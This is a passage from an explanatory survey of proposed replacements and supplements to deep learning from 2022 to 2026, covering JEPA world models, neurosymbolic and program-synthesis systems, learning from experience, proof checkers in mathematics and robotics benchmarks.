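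This weakens the argument that people must build knowledge into a network directly. The bracket experiments show that people can supply a short generator without knowing what the network will learn from it, but the network still needs a starting bias.

### Structure that doesn't help

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract from data, regardless of its subject. A large set of records from an invented game could have high epiplexity and still be useless for medicine. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, and it did not improve performance on their chess puzzles.

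Some structured data harm performance. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried a first training stage in which models learned to remove repeated items from a list, and average benchmark scores fell by 7.2 points. They suggest that this task requires a model to remember which items have appeared but not where. The best generator also depends on what the model trains on next. Lee and colleagues found that simpler automata worked best before training on code, while more complex ones worked best before mathematics and web text. They measured complexity with gzip, which counts noise as well as structure, so their result doesn't test epiplexity directly.

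The estimates also include information that a model later forgets. Qiu and colleagues note that their measure can only grow during training, even if new data overwrite what the model learned earlier. This matters when the first stage of training uses automata, because Stern and colleagues found that the models soon lost much of what they had learned about them.

It is also not yet practical to train a network to seek out high epiplexity as it learns. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method of estimating epiplexity naturally provides a low-compute signal for each batch of data. For now, a developer who wants to know whether a generator will help with a task has to train a model on its output and test the model on that task.

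## What the proposed replacements and supplements consist of, 2022–2026

Generated data change what a network learns from, but the network and its training stay the same. Since 2022, several well-known critics of language models have also worked on changing the method, though most of them would keep deep learning.

| Programme | Main idea | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture | Predict an abstract description of what comes next, not every detail | Language models, but not deep learning |
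| Marcus's neurosymbolic systems | Join networks to explicit rules, programs or proof checkers | Nothing, since it adds to deep learning |
| Chollet's program synthesis | Search for a program that fits a few examples, with a network guiding the search | Nothing, since it adds to deep learning |
| Sutton and Silver's learning from experience | Learn continually from the results of actions | Human text as the main source of knowledge |
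| Byrnes's brain-like reinforcement learning | Build a world model from scratch, steered by innate rewards | Language models, and perhaps deep learning |

### Predicting a description instead of every pixel

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. He thinks intelligence depends on a world model and that predicting every detail of a video is hopeless. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A network that minimises squared error on the next frame's pixels does best by predicting a faint ball on each side, which matches neither outcome.

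A JEPA has an encoder, which turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates the next frame's list from the current one. Training can adjust both, so the encoder can reduce the prediction error by leaving out whatever the predictor can't estimate. If a bottle falls, the list might record that it will hit the floor and splash, but not where each droplet will land. Both parts are ordinary deep networks trained with a new self-supervised objective, so a JEPA is still deep learning.

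This objective has an easy but useless solution. If the encoder produces the same list for every frame, the predictor is always right. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevented this with a two-part loss:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + 0.1 × G

Here ẑ is the predicted list, z is the actual one, and G measures how far the lists for many frames are from having a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread in every direction. Identical lists have no spread, so G penalises them heavily.

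The preference for a Gaussian spread is an inductive bias and, like any other, suits some worlds better than others. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that a JEPA with this kind of penalty can recover the variables that govern a scene, such as an object's position. Within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds only if those variables have a Gaussian distribution. LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world has too few variables to fill the spread the penalty requires.

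### From watching to acting

A robot can use a JEPA to plan if the predictor also takes an action as input. The robot encodes a picture of the goal, runs many sequences of actions through the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action or two, looks again, and plans again.

LeWorldModel has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained image network. It also learned something about objects without built-in knowledge of them. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a simulation jumped to a random place, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. Lake and colleagues had written that infants know early on that objects move along continuous paths.

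The best-known result on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025). According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the team trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without rewards or task descriptions. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The system moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved objects to a new place in 65–80% of trials, with people supplying pictures of two intermediate stages.

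V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data, which supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But it also trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so it is still much less sample-efficient than a child.

### How well do these models cope with change?

Two tests from May 2026 support different conclusions. In one, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) paired several frozen video encoders with the same small predictor and compared how well they planned in a simulated workshop. On a task absent from training, the two V-JEPA models kept about 90% of their usual success rate, while an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels never completed the task.

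In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on pushing a block into position. Its success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the background changed colour, and to 12% when the block changed shape. The size of its prediction errors was almost unrelated to whether its plans worked, so an engineer can't rely on a low training loss as a sign that the model will plan well.

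The V-JEPA encoders were trained on a vast range of video and LeWorldModel only on the simulation, so the data probably account for much of the difference. The objective seems to matter too, because the encoder that reconstructed pixels was also trained on a large video collection. Both tests were simulations, however, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that current benchmarks provide little information about contact, force, soft materials or recovery from mistakes.

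LeCun's argument against predicting pixels is also weaker than it was, because it applies to a network that outputs an average of all possible futures. A diffusion model instead starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one possible picture, so it can put the ball clearly on one side of the post. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model of this type that generates up to a minute of sharp video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. LeCun can still argue that a planner comparing many possible futures shouldn't have to draw each one, because drawing takes extra computation. The speed of LeWorldModel supports this argument.

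### The same idea applied to text

A JEPA can also learn from text, by learning similar representations for two passages about the same thing. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained one on pairs of captions for the same scene and compared its representations with those of an image network trained without any text. For each item, they found the ten items with the most similar representations in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists.

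Next-word prediction needed 900 million training samples to reach the same overlap that the JEPA reached with 21.6 million, or 42 times as many. A larger JEPA with 109 million weights reached an overlap of 18.4%, compared with 15.4% for a language model with 72 billion weights.

This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but for a narrow ability. The test measures whether two networks group things in the same way, and a model could pass it without being able to write a sentence or follow an argument. The overlap was also only 18.4%, less than two items in ten. Someone also had to know which captions belonged together, and such pairs carry information about what to ignore, as rotated copies of a photograph do. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) introduces a method that finds suitable pairs automatically, which removes part of this objection. Its JEPA, trained on Wikipedia, matched the image network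 better than language models with up to 284 billion weights did.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up developing world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round but had no product by June 2026. In April, LeCun said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

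### Networks joined to explicit symbols

Marcus's case for neurosymbolic systems is that their explicit rules would supply the priors his 1997 networks lacked when they failed to copy odd numbers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, is a good test because the team measured what each part contributed. A symbolic program applies the rules of geometry to a diagram and derives everything that follows. If this doesn't prove the theorem, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself, 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the language model. The symbolic program also generated the language model's training data, about 100 million synthetic examples.

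AlphaGeometry works because geometry has a short, complete list of rules. Marcus also wants explicit representations of objects, causes and other minds, and no comparable list exists for those. The strongest result for this part of his programme comes from Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, who in 2021 built a game-playing system with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned 90 simple video games in minutes, about as efficiently as people. The system did not use deep learning, so for these games it is a replacement rather than a supplement. But it received a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, and the games were written in a design language that closely matched its built-in concepts. Nobody has shown that this approach works in everyday settings such as a kitchen or a street.

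### Searching for programs

Chollet also argues from how little data an exact rule should need. *Deep Learning with Python* uses the example of sorting five numbers. A network needs a great many examples, still makes occasional mistakes and has to be retrained to sort ten numbers. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length, and two or three examples are enough to check the code.

Program synthesis looks for such code by searching, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If a language has 50 commands, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten commands. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three plausible commands at each step, 59,049 programs remain, which a computer can test almost instantly. Identifying one program takes about 56 bits of information without the network and 16 with it, so the network acts as a prior that supplies about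 40 bits. Chollet calls program synthesis a complement to deep learning, not a replacement for it.

One of the best published results came from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, took 49.

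AlphaEvolve needs a test that can score any program quickly, and many tasks lack one. Chollet also wants a system that turns its solutions into reusable parts, stores them in a shared library and builds new programs from them in any field. No published system does this on a large scale. Language models trained on code have learned to write long programs directly, although the textbook says synthesis can produce only very short ones. Much of the guidance Chollet asked for has therefore come from ordinary training on data, and search has played a smaller part than he expected.

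### Learning from experience

In the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data are running out and can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over years from their own actions. The rewards would come from the world, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

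Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, keeping what worked. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

AlphaProof also used a pretrained language model, so it shows that experience can add to human data but not that experience can replace it. Mathematics suits the method unusually well because a computer can check an answer. An agent giving health advice might wait years to find out whether it worked, and the outcome would depend on many things besides the advice.

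Continual learning is also difficult because standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn, as Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of picture, then two others, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would score. Resetting a few little-used units at every step largely prevented the decline. Sutton's own remedy is therefore a small change to deep learning. It preserves the ability to learn new tasks, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can acquire the breadth of a language model from its own experience alone.

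### Byrnes's brain-like alternative

Byrnes's proposal is the most speculative. He divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns almost everything from scratch, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose innate circuits supply rewards. The large part builds a world model, uses it to think through possible plans, and comes to favour those that lead to reward. Evolution provides the learning algorithm and the rewards, which can fit in a genome, rather than a store of facts about the world.

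His reason is sample efficiency, particularly that no known general algorithm could learn to drive from a teenager's experience. He adds that people learn throughout their lives and never train by reproducing someone else's output token by token. He guesses that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train and run a system at human level and speed. However, a card only just fast enough to run the system at human speed would need 18 years to give it 18 years of experience.

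Nobody has written down the brain's learning algorithm in enough detail to run it, so there is no result to judge. The closest working systems are MuZero and its descendants, which also plan with a learned model and use deep learning. The brain's algorithm could therefore be either a replacement for current methods or an improved version of them.

### Are present methods enough?

Wilson and others take the opposite view, that general networks are already enough for most problems people can solve on paper. They think the remaining work is mostly to improve data, training and computation, and that a preference for simple solutions provides much of what the critics want from built-in structure.

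The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report published in March 2025, and 76% of the 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was only about scaling, so this majority probably includes many people who would add to deep learning and few who would abandon it. The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026, which bear directly on Wilson's claim.

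### What the proof checker contributed

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Both supporters of deep learning and those who think AI needs more can cite the result, because neural networks found the proof and a symbolic program confirmed that every step follows.

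A proof checker's verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one bit. Picking out the single valid proof among 1,000 attempts supplies about ten bits, while a long proof contains many thousands. Error messages add more, but they mostly show where an argument fails, not how to repair it. Nearly all the information in a new proof must therefore come from the network and from the earlier mathematics it draws on, some of which people have written into Lean's library.

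But those few bits can matter a great deal, because errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each step is independently right 99.9% of the time, a proof of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of having no errors. A checker lets the network find and correct each mistake before going on, whereas a mathematician without one might need months to check such a proof.

Networks can also do a great deal of mathematics without a checker. At the 2025 olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed Lean to reach silver. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single model, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% came with computer-checkable code, so more than half had no complete formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error,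 according to Retraction Watch, which is the sort of mistake a checker catches.

These results mainly support scaling as a route to discovery and hybrids as a route to reliability. They fit well with Wilson's claim about problems on paper. However, developers rarely publish how they train their models, and if they used Lean's verdicts as rewards, the checker contributed more than is visible in the finished proofs. Lean also contains nothing like the knowledge of objects and causes that Marcus wanted to build in. Its core is a small set of logical rules, and the network alone chooses what to try.

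### Robots, cars and house cats

Fewer problems in the physical world come with a checker. In July 2026, The Next Web reports, LeCun pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He said no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. In April he had called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

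Two results from November 2026 contradict the stronger statement. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which shows that a model whose knowledge comes largely from text can choose useful physical actions.

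LeCun's July list still holds. The factory trial was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts would drop or misplace 20 items while putting away 500. A home also changes constantly, and nobody can arrange it to suit the robot. The simulated humanoid failed in more than a third of its attempts, even though it didn't have to deal with the friction, wear and soft objects of a real house.

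Self-driving cars provide more support for supplementing deep learning. *Deep Learning with Python* describes Waymo's cars as hybrids, in which neural networks interpret data from cameras and other sensors, while a three-dimensional model of the surroundings contains many assumptions written by engineers. These cars carry paying passengers in several cities. The hand-written part may not always be necessary, since AlphaZero's successors learned to do without the rules their designers had first supplied.

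The clearest comparison between LeCun's approach and its rivals comes from a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. *LeanWAM* (2026) describes a system that predicts abstract descriptions taken from a frozen video model. It succeeded in 98.4% of attempts overall and 98.0% on the longest tasks, where π₀.₅, a robot model built on a network trained on images and text, succeeded in 92.4%. It also did better when the camera moved or the picture was noisy, even though it had no large-scale pretraining on robot data. This is good evidence that abstract prediction can reduce the amount of robot data a system needs. But both systems are deep networks that nearly always succeed at these tasks, and the comparison did not include harder ones such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar house.
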